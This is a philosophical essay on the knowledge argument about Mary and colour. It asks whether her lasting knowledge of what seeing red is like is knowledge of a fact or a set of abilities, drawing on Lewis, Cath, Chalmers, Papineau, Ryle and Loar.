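
Suppose Mary shuts her eyes and says "I still know what it is like to see red". On the split answer, something different makes this true now than before she shut them. This doesn't imply that the word "know" has changed its meaning. Suppose a club admits members and their guests. A man's membership runs out at noon, and a friend signs him in. He is still entitled to be there, and "entitled" means what it meant in the morning. There is no sign of a change of meaning in ordinary speech either. If Anna is staring at a tomato and Ben is asleep, we can say that they both know what red looks like, and it doesn't sound like a pun.

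Mary normally gains Lewis's abilities while she is still looking at the tomato. Her awareness and her abilities are then each enough for her to know what it is like to see red, so she still knows after she shuts her eyes. The exception is something like red17, where she gains no such abilities, and the split answer implies that her knowledge lapses as she turns away. It seems right that she still knows what it is like to see a dark red of roughly that sort, but no longer knows what it is like to see that exact shade.

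A more serious problem for the split answer is explaining why noticing red and being able to imagine it a week later should both count as knowing what red is like. The club has a reason to treat members and guests alike, since it wants both to be able to use its rooms. The split answer needs a similar reason. It isn't enough that the first condition leads to the second, since taking swimming lessons leads to being able to swim but doesn't itself count as knowing how.

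One answer is that in both cases the person knows how red looks, and her later abilities come from this knowledge. Coleman, in *Phenomenal Knowledge and Abilities*, holds that knowing what redness is like grounds Mary's ability to recognise and remember the experience. He does not mean that the knowledge comes first in time. Gertler has similarly argued that a person can recognise experiences of red by their phenomenal character because she knows what they are like, not the other way round. If Coleman and Gertler are right, the split answer is wrong about the second stage, because the abilities are effects of what Mary knows. She would then have a single kind of knowledge while looking at the tomato and keep it when she shuts her eyes. This knowledge could not consist in noticing the experience, because she has stopped noticing it by then.

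Lewis could agree that something in Mary explains her abilities but deny that it is knowledge. In his imaginary machine, a template explains why the machine can recognise a pattern, but the template is only a mechanism. Seeing the tomato may have left a similar trace in Mary's brain. To show that she has kept more than such a trace, Coleman and Gertler would need to say what she knows about red while she is thinking about something else.

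## Knowing as a stored belief about how the experience feels

The factual view gives Coleman and Gertler the answer they need. While Mary is thinking about lunch, she still knows that seeing red feels a certain way. She formed that belief when she looked at the tomato and has kept it, as she has kept her belief that tomatoes are fruit. The belief would also explain her abilities. Mary can picture and recognise red because she knows how it looks, just as a man can go straight to the right drawer because he knows where the scissors are.

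Defenders of the view have to give a reason to think that Mary knows a fact at all, and to explain how she can have a belief about the look of red when nothing in her mind has that look.

### Knowing where, knowing who, knowing what it is like

The usual reason for this view comes from grammar. Carl Ginet set out the main idea in 1975, but according to Cath, most people writing about Mary accepted it only much later, through the work of William Lycan and others. If Hannah knows where Bill is, there is some place where she knows he is. If she knows who rang, there is some person she knows rang. The words after "knows" contain a question, and the sentence is true if she knows an answer to it. "Hannah knows what it is like to see blue" has the same form. Lycan took it to mean, roughly, that she knows that it is like Q to see blue, where "Q" names some inner quality.

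Stoljar agrees with Lycan about the pattern but not the answer, since it is unclear what "like" means in "it is like Q". He thinks knowing what it is like to see blue is closer to knowing how it feels. Other languages support this reading. Grzankowski and Tye quote his observation that German, Hungarian, Portuguese and Russian versions of Nagel's title "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" use a word nearer to "how". On his fuller account, which Cath adopts, Hannah knows what it is like to ride a bicycle if there is some way such that she knows that riding one affects a person in that way. The effect is usually a feeling, but it needn't be. For example, someone who asks what it has been like for the UK to leave the EU may only want to hear about the economy.

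In a different argument, reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Loar held that people put what they know about experiences into "if" clauses, as in "if pains feel like such and such, then ...", and that a skill can't go there. Suppose the woman who broke her arm at nine falls on the stairs at forty and hurts her ankle. She might reason that if a broken bone feels the way her arm did, the ankle isn't broken. No doubt she is using an ability to imagine the old pain and compare it with the new one, as Lewis could say. But she also draws a conclusion from the comparison, which requires a belief about how broken bones feel, and she seems to have had that belief since she was nine.

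### Wondering about an experience and hating it

The grammar is less simple than Lycan supposed, because "knows where" and similar phrases have two readings. In Stoljar's example, "Alice knows where the conference is" usually means that she knows an answer to the question of where it is, namely that it is in Rio. He calls this the interrogative reading. But "where the conference is" can also refer to Rio itself, so that the sentence means that Alice knows Rio. Linguists call this the free relative reading. Similarly, "Mary knows what it is like to see red" can mean that she knows an answer to a question, or that she knows a certain type of experience. Other verbs allow only one reading or strongly favour one. For example, a man who hates what it is like to have toothache hates the feeling, not a fact about it.

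This lets Conee accept the argument from grammar about the interrogative reading and keep his acquaintance hypothesis, which he can say concerns the other reading. Stoljar suggests a similar repair for Lewis, who could say that Mary's new abilities amount to knowing the experience and stop calling them know-how. He would then not have to answer philosophers who think know-how is itself factual.

The two readings also suggest a quick reply to Jackson. In her room Mary doesn't know the experience of red, but she might still know every fact about it, just as someone who has never been to Rio might know every fact about Rio. She also knows at least one answer to "What is it like to see red?", since she knows that it is more like seeing grey than like playing the piano. So perhaps the argument seemed good only because people confused the two readings.

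Stoljar thinks this reply fails, because Jackson's defenders can restate the argument without the ambiguous phrase "knows what it is like". Mary could already be familiar with the experience, as Marianna is after a day among coloured chairs. She may still be unable to tell from her physical knowledge whether she will have that experience when she sees a ripe tomato. If so, there is a fact about what she will experience that she doesn't know.

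Cath adds a test that poses a problem for Conee's view. On seeing the tomato, Mary might well say that she always wondered what it is like to see something red, and now she knows. What someone wonders is always a question, not a thing such as a city or a feeling, so what Mary now knows must be an answer, whatever else she has gained. The test works just as well after she has looked away. A week later, with her eyes shut, she could say that she used to wonder what seeing red was like and has known since she saw the tomato.

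The fact that Mary wondered what seeing red is like and now says she knows isn't enough to show that she has gained a belief, because a boy can wonder how to whistle and say the same once he can do it. Philosophers who think know-how is knowledge of facts will say that the boy has learned a fact, but followers of Ryle will say that he is reporting a new ability. A better reason to think that Mary has an answer is that she could have had a wrong one. If mislabelled paint led her to take green for red, she would have a false belief about what seeing red is like, whereas an ability such as whistling can be poor but not false.

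### A belief about red when nothing looks red

Beliefs can last, but a person can't have a belief about something without some way of thinking of it. While Mary is looking at the tomato, she can think "this is how red looks", but when she shuts her eyes, "this" no longer picks anything out. She could think of it instead as "the look that tomatoes have", but then her belief would be one she already had in her room.

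Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, distinguishes several concepts of the look of red. One picks it out as the quality that red things usually cause in people like me. Another picks it out as "this quality", whatever it happens to be. A thinker can have both concepts without knowing which quality it is. Mary gains a further concept, which Chalmers calls a pure phenomenal concept, that picks the quality out by how it feels. It differs from "this quality" much as "circle" differs from "this shape". If Jill shows Jack her favourite shape, he can think that her favourite shape is this one, and also that this shape is a circle. The second thought is informative about the shape he is looking at. Similarly, when Mary applies her new concept to the quality in front of her, her thought has real content, unlike the empty thought that this is this.

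Chalmers then distinguishes two kinds of pure phenomenal concept. Mary forms a direct phenomenal concept by attending to her experience, and the quality she attends to partly determines what the concept is about. If the tomato had looked green to her, she would have formed a concept of that look instead. A direct concept lasts only as long as the experience, or perhaps a few moments longer while a vivid image lingers. A standing phenomenal concept can outlast the experience. Chalmers says Mary can still think that tomatoes look that way when she is back in her black-and-white room, has her eyes shut, or is looking at green grass. Her belief still rules out their looking to her the way grass does.

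A standing concept is usually coarser than the direct concept it replaces. Mary can have a direct concept of red17 while she looks at the rose, but afterwards she is likely to have only a concept of a darkish red. This is the right result in Tye's case. Her belief about how the rose looked becomes less exact, which explains what she loses without supposing that she changes from one kind of knowledge to another.

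Mary's stored beliefs are also more open to error. Chalmers argues that if she applies a direct concept to the very experience from which she formed it, her belief can't be false, because the quality of that experience gave the concept its content. Beliefs that use standing concepts can be false. For example, someone expecting a burn may briefly mistake a cold sensation for a hot one. A defender of the factual view should accept this, since most stored beliefs can be wrong.

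Chalmers doesn't fully analyse what makes a standing concept a concept of red and not of green. He finds it plausible that the answer combines faint, idea-like states related to the original experience, dispositions to have such states, and dispositions to recognise the quality. Mary has no faint ideas of red while she thinks about lunch, so only the dispositions are left, and they look very much like Lewis's abilities to imagine and recognise. The two views still differ, though Lewis might say that this concedes his point. Lewis takes the abilities to be the whole of her knowledge, while on Chalmers's suggestion the dispositions give her a concept, which she uses in beliefs that can be true or false, such as the belief that her sister is seeing red.

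Chalmers assumes from the start, without arguing for it, that Mary learns a fact, and he tells readers who disagree that they may want to stop reading. His account gives the factual view a way to explain how she still knows what seeing red is like when her eyes are closed.

### Thinking about an experience one is not having

The physicalist David Papineau had to change his theory to deal with the same problem. In *Thinking about Consciousness* (2002), he had proposed that people think about experiences much as they quote words. A thought about seeing red had the form "the experience: —", and a person could have the thought only by filling the blank with the experience itself or an imagined copy of it.

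Suppose that Mary has seen a red rose and gone home. It seems quite possible for her to think, truly, "I am not now having that experience". The old theory could allow this, because she might be imagining red at the time. But she could also think, truly, that she is neither having the experience nor imagining it. On the old theory this thought could never be true, because she would have to have the experience or imagine it to think the thought at all. Papineau, in *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, says that Tim Crane and Scott Sturgeon had long pressed him on this point. Crane accepted that people acquire some concepts through experience, but denied that there are any phenomenal concepts of the sort Papineau had described.

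Papineau's new theory starts from how you think about a bird. When you first see the bird, the sight sets up a stored pattern, which he calls a sensory template. The template becomes active again when you next see the bird or picture it, and you attach to it whatever you find out about the bird, such as that it sings well. A concept of an experience, such as seeing the bird, uses the same sort of template. It is a concept of the experience rather than of the bird because of the kind of information you are ready to attach to it. If you expect the thing you are thinking about to stop when you close your eyes and to go fuzzy when you are tired, you are thinking about the visual experience.

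You can also think "that bird must nest near here" without seeing or picturing the bird. Papineau explains this by supposing that you have copied your information about the bird into a second, non-sensory store, which he calls a "file". Using this file, you can still think about the same bird. He suspects that only creatures with language can do this, because language lets people learn about things they have never perceived, and they need somewhere to store that information. If Mary has a file of this kind for the experience of red, she can think about the experience without having or imagining it, and so can truly think that she is doing neither.

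This is a believable account of a passing thought about an absent experience, but it doesn't quite explain what Mary knows at lunch, when she isn't thinking about red. Papineau says in a note that he is concerned with thoughts people are actually having, not standing ones. The file is an obvious place to store standing knowledge, but it may outlast the knowledge. According to Papineau, you can still believe that a bird you once saw was female after the template has faded and you can no longer recognise or picture the bird. Similarly, an old woman who went blind in childhood might have forgotten how red looked but still believe that seeing it was wonderful, and mean the right experience. Her belief is true, but most people would say that she no longer knows what the experience is like. A defender of the factual view therefore has to say what more she needs.

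### Needing the experience and needing only an answer

Cath has the most developed proposal. He begins with two conditions, both of which sound right:

- A person knows what it is like to do something only if she has had an experience of doing it.
- A person knows what it is like to do something only if she knows an answer to the question "What is it like to do it?"

It is odd that both conditions hold, though they don't contradict each other. People can normally know a fact about a thing without having had it. Cath notes, for example, that he can know that houses are overpriced without ever having had an overpriced house. People also learn most facts by being told them. So if Mary needs only an answer, it is unclear why she had to see the tomato.

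The second condition isn't enough on its own either, because someone can have a true answer to the question without knowing what the experience is like. Hannah, who has never been on a bicycle, watches a cyclist go past and thinks that riding a bicycle feels *that* way, meaning the way it feels to him. Her thought is true and answers the question. Tye imagined Mary in her room with a cerebroscope, a device that displays the exact brain state of someone who is seeing red. If physicalists are right that this state is the experience, she can point to the display and correctly think, "That is what seeing red is like." Yet neither Hannah nor Mary knows what the experience she is thinking about is like.

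Most defenders of the factual view respond that a person must know the answer in a special way. For instance, she must use a concept that only the experience could have given her, or her reason for the answer must be her own acquaintance with the experience, as Grzankowski and Tye require. Cath thinks something of the kind is correct, but he recognizes that it can look ad hoc. Knowing when a play starts has no such condition, so defenders need to explain why knowing what red is like should have one.

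He answers that other kinds of knowledge have such conditions too. James correctly believes that a certain bookshop is on Flinders Street in Melbourne. He knows almost nothing else about where it is, doesn't know that part of the city, and couldn't find the shop. If you were lost with him, it would be natural to tell him that he doesn't know where the bookshop is. He may have good grounds for his belief, but it doesn't help him get there.

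To explain this, Cath draws on two ideas about why people say who knows what. Edward Craig thought that they want to identify good informants. Katherine Hawley pointed out that they often want someone who can do something for them. A man with a leaking pipe looks for someone who knows how to fix it because he wants it fixed, and he may not want to learn how. Hawley calls people like him clients. An informant's belief needs to have come about in the right way, from good evidence or a reliable method, and Cath calls such features upstream. A client is interested in what the belief will enable its owner to do, which is a downstream feature.

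The head chef looking for a deputy is a client, since she wants the cook to use his knowledge of flavours and doesn't need him to pass it on. On Cath's downstream account, when people say that someone knows what an experience is like, they usually mean that he has a true belief about how it feels. They also mean that he holds this belief in a way that lets him imagine and recognise the experience and judge, when he does, that this is how it feels. Hannah's belief about cycling doesn't let her do any of this, and neither does the blind woman's belief that red was wonderful.

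Knowing what an experience is like requires abilities that, as Lewis said, people normally get by having the experience, so people reasonably assume that anyone who knows what it is like must have had it. The first condition therefore holds in ordinary circumstances but not always, since Lewis's magician could give someone the abilities directly. The second condition always holds, because having the right belief is always part of the knowledge. The extra requirement is no longer ad hoc, because it is the one that James failed to meet.

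The account suits Mary at lunch particularly well because it doesn't require anything to be going on in her at the time. She only needs a belief that she could use if the occasion arose, and she has one.

Another of Cath's cases shows a drawback of this view. Before her release, a source who is usually reliable tells Mary that a cupboard holds thousands of envelopes, each with a sheet of red paper inside. In fact all but one of the sheets are green. By luck she picks the envelope with the red sheet, looks at it, and believes that this is how it feels to see red. Philosophers usually deny that a belief that is true by luck is knowledge. But if someone now needed Mary to find the red tube in a box of unlabelled paints, Cath suspects we would say that she knows what red is like. He takes this to support his account, because the luck involved in forming her belief makes no difference to what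 she can do. But if he is right, what he calls factual knowledge need not meet a standard that most philosophers set for knowing facts. A critic could fairly say that, on his view, knowing what an experience is like is just having a true belief together with Lewis's abilities.

Cath also leaves open how the belief and the abilities are related. The belief might explain the abilities, as Gertler's argument requires, or having the belief might partly consist in having them, as some philosophers say of beliefs in general. If the second view is right, the belief can't explain the abilities the way knowing about the drawer explains finding the scissors. The factual view would still be true, but it would lose one of its main attractions.

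### An old fact under a new concept

Mary could learn a fact when she sees the tomato without Jackson being right, because it might be a fact she already knew in scientific terms. Most physicalists give this reply, and Terence Horgan gave an early version of it in 1984. They hold that the look of red is a physical property of experiences, and that seeing the tomato gives Mary a phenomenal concept of a property she already knew all about under a scientific concept. She couldn't have reasoned her way from the scientific concept to the phenomenal one, so she gains a belief she couldn't have had before, and it counts as knowledge. But the belief is true because of a physical fact that was in her textbooks. These physicalists therefore accept a gap between the two sets of concepts but deny that there is a matching gap in the world. Chalmers, who thinks the reply fails, calls their position type-B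 materialism.

The reply lets physicalists accept both the factual view and Lewis's claim that Mary gains no phenomenal information. Stoljar explains that Tye distinguished two senses of "learning". One is gaining information in Lewis's sense, by ruling out possibilities. The other is coming to think new thoughts, which need not rule any out. If physicalism is true and Mary knew all the physical facts, she can learn what red is like only in the second sense. Her new belief then answers the question she used to wonder about, even though it rules out no possibility that those facts left open.

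It also explains why Jackson's argument is tempting. Because nobody can reason from one concept to the other, it seems possible that everything in the textbooks is true and yet red looks some other way, or no way at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the reply regard this apparent possibility as an illusion caused by having two independent concepts of one thing.

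Defenders of this reply disagree about what phenomenal concepts are. John Perry compared Mary's discovery to finding out that today is Sunday, where the new element is a word like "today" or "this". Chalmers objects that Mary learns more than this, because she learns that this quality is such-and-such, and the "such-and-such" is what is new to her. Papineau now agrees, for different reasons, that her concept isn't a demonstrative. Loar took it to be an ability to recognise an experience when it occurs, which would bring the reply closer to Lewis's view.

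Grzankowski and Tye deny that there are concepts a person can get only by having an experience. They use Tyler Burge's example of a patient who tells his doctor he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so the patient is wrong, but he accepts the correction, which suggests he shared the doctor's concept all along without fully understanding it. Mary has spent years discussing red with people who can see it, so she should have their concepts too. Torin Alter replied that having a concept secondhand isn't the same as mastering it, and that Mary masters hers only when she sees red. Physicalists don't need to settle this dispute. If Grzankowski and Tye are right, Mary knows the same fact through the same thought as before, but her reason for believing it has changed.

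Dualists have a more general answer. Someone can know that the morning star is a planet without knowing that the evening star is, although both are Venus, because people pick Venus out by two different properties. One is being visible at a certain time in the morning, and the other is being visible at a certain time in the evening. If Mary can know one fact about red experiences in two ways, she should likewise be picking out those experiences by two different properties. Her textbooks give her a physical one. The other seems to be how the experience feels, and a dualist will say that if that were physical too, she should already have known about it. Stephen White developed this argument at length, and Chalmers has made a similar point. If they are right, physicalists who appeal to a second concept still need a non-physical property to explain how that concept picks out the experience.

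Loar replied that a phenomenal concept refers to an experience directly, because experiences of that kind trigger it, rather than through some further property, as "the evening star" does. This blocks the argument as stated. But many things can trigger a response in a person who has no idea what they are, and Mary does seem to have an idea of what red looks like. Joseph Levine and others object that such a causal link leaves out how the look of red is present to her mind.

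Philip Goff thinks that the knowledge argument doesn't defeat the old-fact reply by itself, but does with the added premise that Mary's new concept reveals what the experience really is. If it does, she learns the nature of the experience when she sees the tomato. But if physicalism were true, she would have known that already, since she knew all the physical facts. A physicalist can deny the added premise and say that her concept lets her identify the experience without showing her what it consists of, much as people could identify water by its taste before anyone knew about hydrogen. Tye took a bolder line in 1995, accepting that nobody fully understands the nature of a colour experience without a phenomenal concept of it, but holding that this nature is physical.

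Goff's premise is most plausible for someone looking at a tomato. It is less plausible for Mary at lunch, when she is no longer seeing red, because her concept of red is then coarser and may get its content largely from dispositions. But this doesn't help physicalists much. If Mary learned something about the nature of the experience by looking at the tomato, and her textbooks had left it out, then physicalism is false even if she has since forgotten it.

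## The comparison with the multiplication tables

A woman who learned her multiplication tables at school knows that 7 × 8 = 56 even while she is asleep, and she may go for weeks without thinking of it. Mary's knowledge of red at lunch is much the same, available to her but not in use. This doesn't show that it is a skill rather than knowledge of a fact, because the woman's knowledge of the product is also available but not in use, and it is clearly knowledge of a fact.

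### What "dispositional" leaves open

Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, gave the classic account of knowledge and belief as dispositions. A glass is brittle even when nothing is breaking it, because to call it brittle is to say that it would shatter if struck. Ryle thought that people ordinarily use "know" and "believe" in a similar way, except that these dispositions can show themselves in any number of ways. A man can believe that the earth is round without ever reciting this to himself, so long as he draws the right conclusions and says and imagines the right things. A skater who keeps telling himself that the ice will hold, but stays near the edge and calls his children away from the middle, doubts that it will.

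Ryle's examples here are beliefs that something is so, but he also took knowing how to do something to be a disposition. So calling a piece of knowledge dispositional doesn't settle whether it is knowledge of a fact.

A physicalist who says only that Mary gains a lasting disposition has therefore not yet denied that she learns a fact. In *Something Like Ability*, Noordhof (2003) describes the ability reply to Jackson as claiming both that knowing what an experience is like consists in abilities and that there are no "phenomenal propositions", truths about how experiences feel of the kind Mary is supposed to learn. Noordhof rejects both claims, although he also denies that knowing such a truth is part of knowing what an experience is like. *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* similarly objects that equating what Mary learns with a set of abilities does not settle whether gaining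 them involves learning new facts, so we have to re-examine Mary's case to find out.

Lewis didn't rely on the word "dispositional", since he argued separately against phenomenal information. But anyone who thinks Mary's standing knowledge is obviously not factual, just because it is standing, needs to identify a difference between knowing what red is like and knowing a product from the multiplication tables.

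### Recalling a product and recalling a colour

The two cases seem to differ in what recall involves. If you ask the woman what 7 × 8 is, she says "fifty-six", and there is nothing more for her to recall. If you ask Mary, with her eyes shut, what red looks like, words don't seem to help. She can say that it is closer to orange than to blue, but she could have said that before she left her room. To recall what she learned from the tomato, she seems to have to picture red or find something red to look at.

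In a later chapter of *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle noticed something similar about tunes. Suppose someone tells a man to think the thought of "Lillibullero", an old marching tune, but forbids him to hum it, listen to it or imagine it. The man would say he had nothing left to think.

One can build an argument against the factual view on this contrast. It is a reconstruction, and neither Ryle nor Lewis put it forward in this form:

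1. A person can recall what 7 × 8 is by producing a true statement, aloud or silently, without having before her an instance of what the statement is about.
2. A person can recall what red looks like only by forming an image of red or by seeing something red again.
3. If what a person has stored is knowledge of a fact, she can recall it in the way she recalls the product, by producing a true statement and without an instance of what it is about.
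4. So what Mary has stored, when she knows what red looks like, is not knowledge of a fact.

Seven rows of eight chairs would be an instance of what the first statement is about, and the woman doesn't need the chairs. An image of red has something of the look of red, which is what Mary is trying to recall, though the image isn't a red thing. The first step is an example of the third step's claim about all factual knowledge, and the argument depends mostly on the third.

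The third step is false. Someone who knows that the German for "bread" is "Brot" can't recall this without producing the word "Brot", at least in her head, and the fact is about that word. Similarly, nobody can recall how a poem begins without producing its opening words. These are ordinary facts that people learn at school and get wrong in examinations.

A defender of the argument might answer that "The German for 'bread' is 'Brot'" is at least a sentence, whereas no sentence contains the look of red. That is true, but it may be due to a limit of sentences rather than a difference between the facts. We make sentences out of sounds and ink, so we can easily put a word into one. If people communicated by holding up coloured cards, they could easily put a colour into a message but would have trouble including the sound of a German word. When Mary thinks "red looks like this" and forms an image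 of red, the image does roughly what the quoted word does in the sentence about bread. Papineau once modelled all thoughts about experiences on quotation. He had to give that up as a general account, but it remains a reasonable description of Mary's thought.

Tunes and faces are closer to colours, because most people can't put them into words either. In a copyright case, a witness might swear that a song she heard in 1974 went like *this*, and hum it. If her memory is wrong, she has told the court something false, and if she knows it is wrong, she has lied. Another witness may look at a police artist's drawing and say that the man's eyes were not like that, although she couldn't have described them beforehand. Each witness seems to know a fact that she can convey only by producing an example or being shown one.

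Ryle's account doesn't reliably support either side. He held that a man can know a tune without knowing its name, reading music or being able to whistle it, as long as he can recognise it. He recognises it if, for example, he expects the bars that come next, notices a wrong note, or can pick out which of several people is whistling it. Similarly, a child who finds the thimble in a party game has learned and not forgotten what thimbles look like, but she needn't picture a thimble to spot one. Ryle summed up knowing how a tune goes as having acquired certain propensities to expect sounds, which is close to Lewis's view of red. But an expectation can be mistaken, and a man who expects the tune to rise at the end of the line seems to think that it does, so describing his knowledge as a set of expectations doesn't remove the facts from it.

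The defender can make the weaker claim that needing an instance is one of several ways in which Mary's knowledge differs from knowing the product, even if this need doesn't by itself show that her knowledge isn't factual. If her knowledge also failed the other usual tests for factual knowledge, the case against the factual view would be strong.

### Whether it can be true or false

Someone who believes that 7 × 8 is 54, rather than 56, has a false belief. Mary's mistake with the mislabelled paint suggests that a belief about what red is like can also be false. But a defender of the ability hypothesis could say that her mistake is about which word goes with which colour. A better case is one in which Mary has all of Lewis's abilities fully intact and still believes something false about what red is like.

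Chalmers distinguishes the quality that red things typically cause in me from the quality they typically cause in people in my community. For most of us these are the same. But he mentions work by Martine Nida-Rümelin, based on the genetics and neurobiology of colour blindness, which gives some reason to think a small fraction of people may have inverted colour vision. Suppose Mary is one of them, and tomatoes look to her the way grass looks to nearly everyone else. After seeing a tomato, she can imagine the experience it gave her, remember it and recognise it later. She also believes that tomatoes give other people the same experience. This belief is false even though nothing is wrong with her abilities, so the belief and the abilities can't be the same thing.

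Lewis could reply that this belief about other people is additional, and that knowing what it is like for *her* to see tomatoes consists in the abilities alone. But Jackson's premises concern exactly what she believes about other people, and she keeps that belief for as long as she keeps the abilities.

There is some evidence of a belief even when nobody else is involved. A man goes to buy paint to match his curtains and remembers them as greener than they are. Holding the tin against the cloth at home, he says, "I thought they were greener than that." He is reporting an opinion, which he gives up because of what he sees. People who whistle a flat note don't say that they thought the note was lower, which is a reason not to describe his remembering as just a poor performance like theirs.

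### Whether one person can tell another

The woman learned the product from a teacher, but nobody could have told Mary what red looks like. This is probably the most striking difference between the two kinds of knowledge. If knowing what an experience is like is knowing the answer to a question, we would expect people to be able to tell others the answer.

To some extent, people do try to teach others what an experience is like. Cath's example is *What It Is Like to Go to War*, by Karl Marlantes, a veteran of the Vietnam War. Marlantes wanted to explain what war was like for him to readers including young people thinking of enlisting and politicians deciding whether to send them. If only people who have been to war can know anything about what it is like, he could not have succeeded with readers who had not.

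Cath's solution is that this knowledge comes in grades, which he names after medals. Each grade involves knowing, of some way it feels to go to war, that this is a way it feels:

- A veteran has gold knowledge, because she thinks of the feeling by means of a concept she formed by attending to her own experience of war.
- An ambulance officer who has read Marlantes may have silver knowledge. She has never been to war, but she has dealt with terrible injuries and people in shock, and the book helps her to see which of those experiences resemble the ones it describes.
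- A reader with no experiences of that sort to draw on has bronze knowledge. She knows some truths about how war feels, but not in a way that depends on having felt anything like it.

People can pass on bronze knowledge directly by telling others. Telling can only help someone gain silver knowledge, by guiding her attempts to imagine an experience she hasn't had. When people say that someone knows what war is like, they usually mean more than bronze knowledge, and Cath thinks this is why such knowledge seems impossible to pass on.

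There may be no silver knowledge of what seeing red is like. Cath reports a suggestion by Amy Kind and Christiana Werner that some experiences may have no parts or structure. If seeing red is like that, it may share nothing with other experiences that Mary could use to imagine it. Kind is not sure that any experiences are that simple. In any case, a lecture on red gives Mary at most bronze knowledge, whereas a sentence about 7 × 8 gives a pupil everything there is to know about the answer.

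But telling someone a fact teaches it to them only if they already have the concepts involved. A two-year-old who can't count and is told that seven eights are fifty-six learns at most to repeat the sounds. On the factual view, Mary in her room is like this child, except that the usual way to get the concept she lacks is to see the colour.

One can check this by considering someone who already has the concept. Marianna had seen coloured slides but not the sky, and she didn't know which slide matched it. If a reliable friend had told her "The sky looks like the second slide", she would have learned what it is like to see a cloudless sky, at least as far as its colour goes. She would have gained a fact that she could store. She would also have become able to imagine the colour of the sky, but only because she knew from that fact which of the colours she could already imagine was the right one.

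So it is hard to tell Mary about red because speech is a poor way of giving someone the means to think about a simple quality for the first time. What she lacks could still be a fact. Lewis would say that those means are abilities, and he may be right. But people who have them can tell one another truths that they couldn't have passed on before.

### Whether it can serve as a premise

A person who knows that 7 × 8 = 56 can use it to work out that sixty chairs are enough for seven tables of eight. She can also reason from a product she doesn't accept. "If 7 × 8 were 54," she might tell a pupil, "then 7 × 9 would be 61, and you know it's 63." Her supposition can be true or false, and she can consider it without believing it.

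Loar's point about "if" clauses was that people do this with experiences too. Suppose Mary has seen the wall painted from the mislabelled tin and begins to have doubts. She might reason that if red looks like this, then fire engines look the same colour as grass, and since people say they don't, the label must be wrong. She starts with a claim about how red looks, draws a consequence from it and then rejects the claim. It is hard to see how an ability could take the place of that claim. Mary could suppose that she has some ability, but she would then be supposing something about herself, whereas her reasoning is about red.

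The defender of the ability hypothesis has a good reply. Mary was looking at the wall at the time, and in other cases of this kind, the thinker has an image in mind that "this" refers to. So Loar's examples show at most that people think truths about experiences while having or imagining them. The rest of the time, they may have no such truth stored, only the ability to produce the image.

The factual view would be stronger if Mary could use her knowledge of red as a premise without forming an image. She can in one way, but so can the blind woman who has forgotten how red looks. If either of them learns that a friend's new car is red, she can conclude, without picturing anything, that the friend has been having an experience that she has had herself. The difference between the two women appears when the reasoning depends on how red looks, for example when Mary judges that the car will clash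 with the friend's orange garage door. Most people would picture the two colours before they answered. Loar's test therefore supports the view that Mary's knowledge supplies her with facts when she uses it, but leaves it uncertain what she has when she isn't using it.

### Whether detail can fade

Memories of experiences, such as Mary's memory of the rose or the man's memory of durian, fade gradually. Knowledge of the product of two numbers doesn't seem to fade in this way. A person who is forgetting 7 × 8 hesitates or says "fifty-four", but she doesn't remember fifty-six less vividly.

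Knowledge of many facts does lose detail, however. Someone who could once recite π to ten decimal places may now remember only that it is about 3.14. Someone who knew the date of a battle may remember only that it took place in the 1640s. Each still knows a fact, but a less precise one. Cath, following the philosopher Carlotta Pavese, makes a similar point about knowing the answers to questions. Marama may know only in part why the Roman Empire fell, or know how it collapsed better than Ari does, without half knowing any single fact. In the first case she knows only some of the facts that answer the question, and in the second she knows a more informative answer than he does.

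Cath also describes a case of Andrew Lee's in which the detail increases. Ms Scarlet has lived in a black-and-white room. One day she spends five minutes looking at a hundred colour chips, each a different shade of red, with a label for the experience it produces. She then takes a test on identifying the experiences without the labels, and does badly. She repeats the viewing and the test every day, and her score slowly improves. On the fifth day she knows only roughly what it is like to see scarlet, and by the hundredth she might know exactly.

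One could explain her progress by saying that she learns a more precise proposition about scarlet each day. On Lee's account, she acquires a series of new phenomenal concepts, each of which rules out more of the ways that scarlet might look. Or one could say that her recognition improves, and that her knowledge becoming more accurate consists in this improvement. Cath doesn't choose between these explanations. The third suits Lewis, but the other two show that a defender of the factual view can explain how knowledge gains or loses detail. Red is special in how the detail is lost. A remembered colour can drift through shades that have no names, whereas a date becomes vague in steps that one could write down.

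### Remembering an answer and working one out

All these tests compare Mary with someone who has an answer in memory. But people can also quickly work out many answers they have never stored. If you ask the woman for 17 × 24, she will probably have to calculate it, for example by adding 17 × 20 (340) and 17 × 4 (68) to get 408. Before she did the sum, she didn't believe that 17 × 24 = 408, but she was able to come to believe it in less than a minute.

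In 1994, the philosopher Robert Audi described this difference as one between dispositional beliefs and dispositions to believe. A dispositional belief is one that a person already holds and can recall, while a disposition to believe is a readiness to form a new belief when she considers the question.

Audi's distinction allows a better version of the argument from difference. Perhaps Mary has no stored belief at lunch about how red looks, but has an ability to form an image of red. Whenever she uses it, she comes to believe that red looks like this. Similarly, someone asked how many windows there are at the front of her house might picture the house and count seven. She may have had no belief about the number until she counted. This version is compatible with everything that Loar's examples establish, since Mary still thinks truths about red whenever she uses her knowledge. On this version,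 she just doesn't store those truths between uses.

The comparison is less useful to physicalists than it looks. If Mary forms a true belief about red every time she pictures it, she presumably formed one when she first saw the tomato. Jackson's argument depends on her learning a fact at that moment, not on how she stores it.

The comparison with calculation doesn't fit very well as an account of storage either. The woman can multiply 18 by 23 for the first time by applying a general method to the numbers. Mary has no general method for working out how a colour looks from its name. Whatever she uses to picture red must already be specific to red, or she would be as likely to picture green.

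Someone who knows the multiplication table is also surprised at once when a bill says "7 × 8 = 54", but she will probably feel no surprise at "17 × 24 = 418" until she checks it. Similarly, if the tomatoes in Mary's kitchen looked blue one morning, she would be startled before she had time to picture a red one. Cath's expected lack of surprise at his mother's face is similar.

This is good evidence that Mary has stored something about the look of red, but not decisive evidence that she has stored a belief. Ryle's listener is surprised by a wrong note because he was ready for the right one, though he may have had no thought about it. A dog can be startled when its dinner smells wrong, and Lewis could say that a blue tomato surprises Mary only because it fails to match a template.

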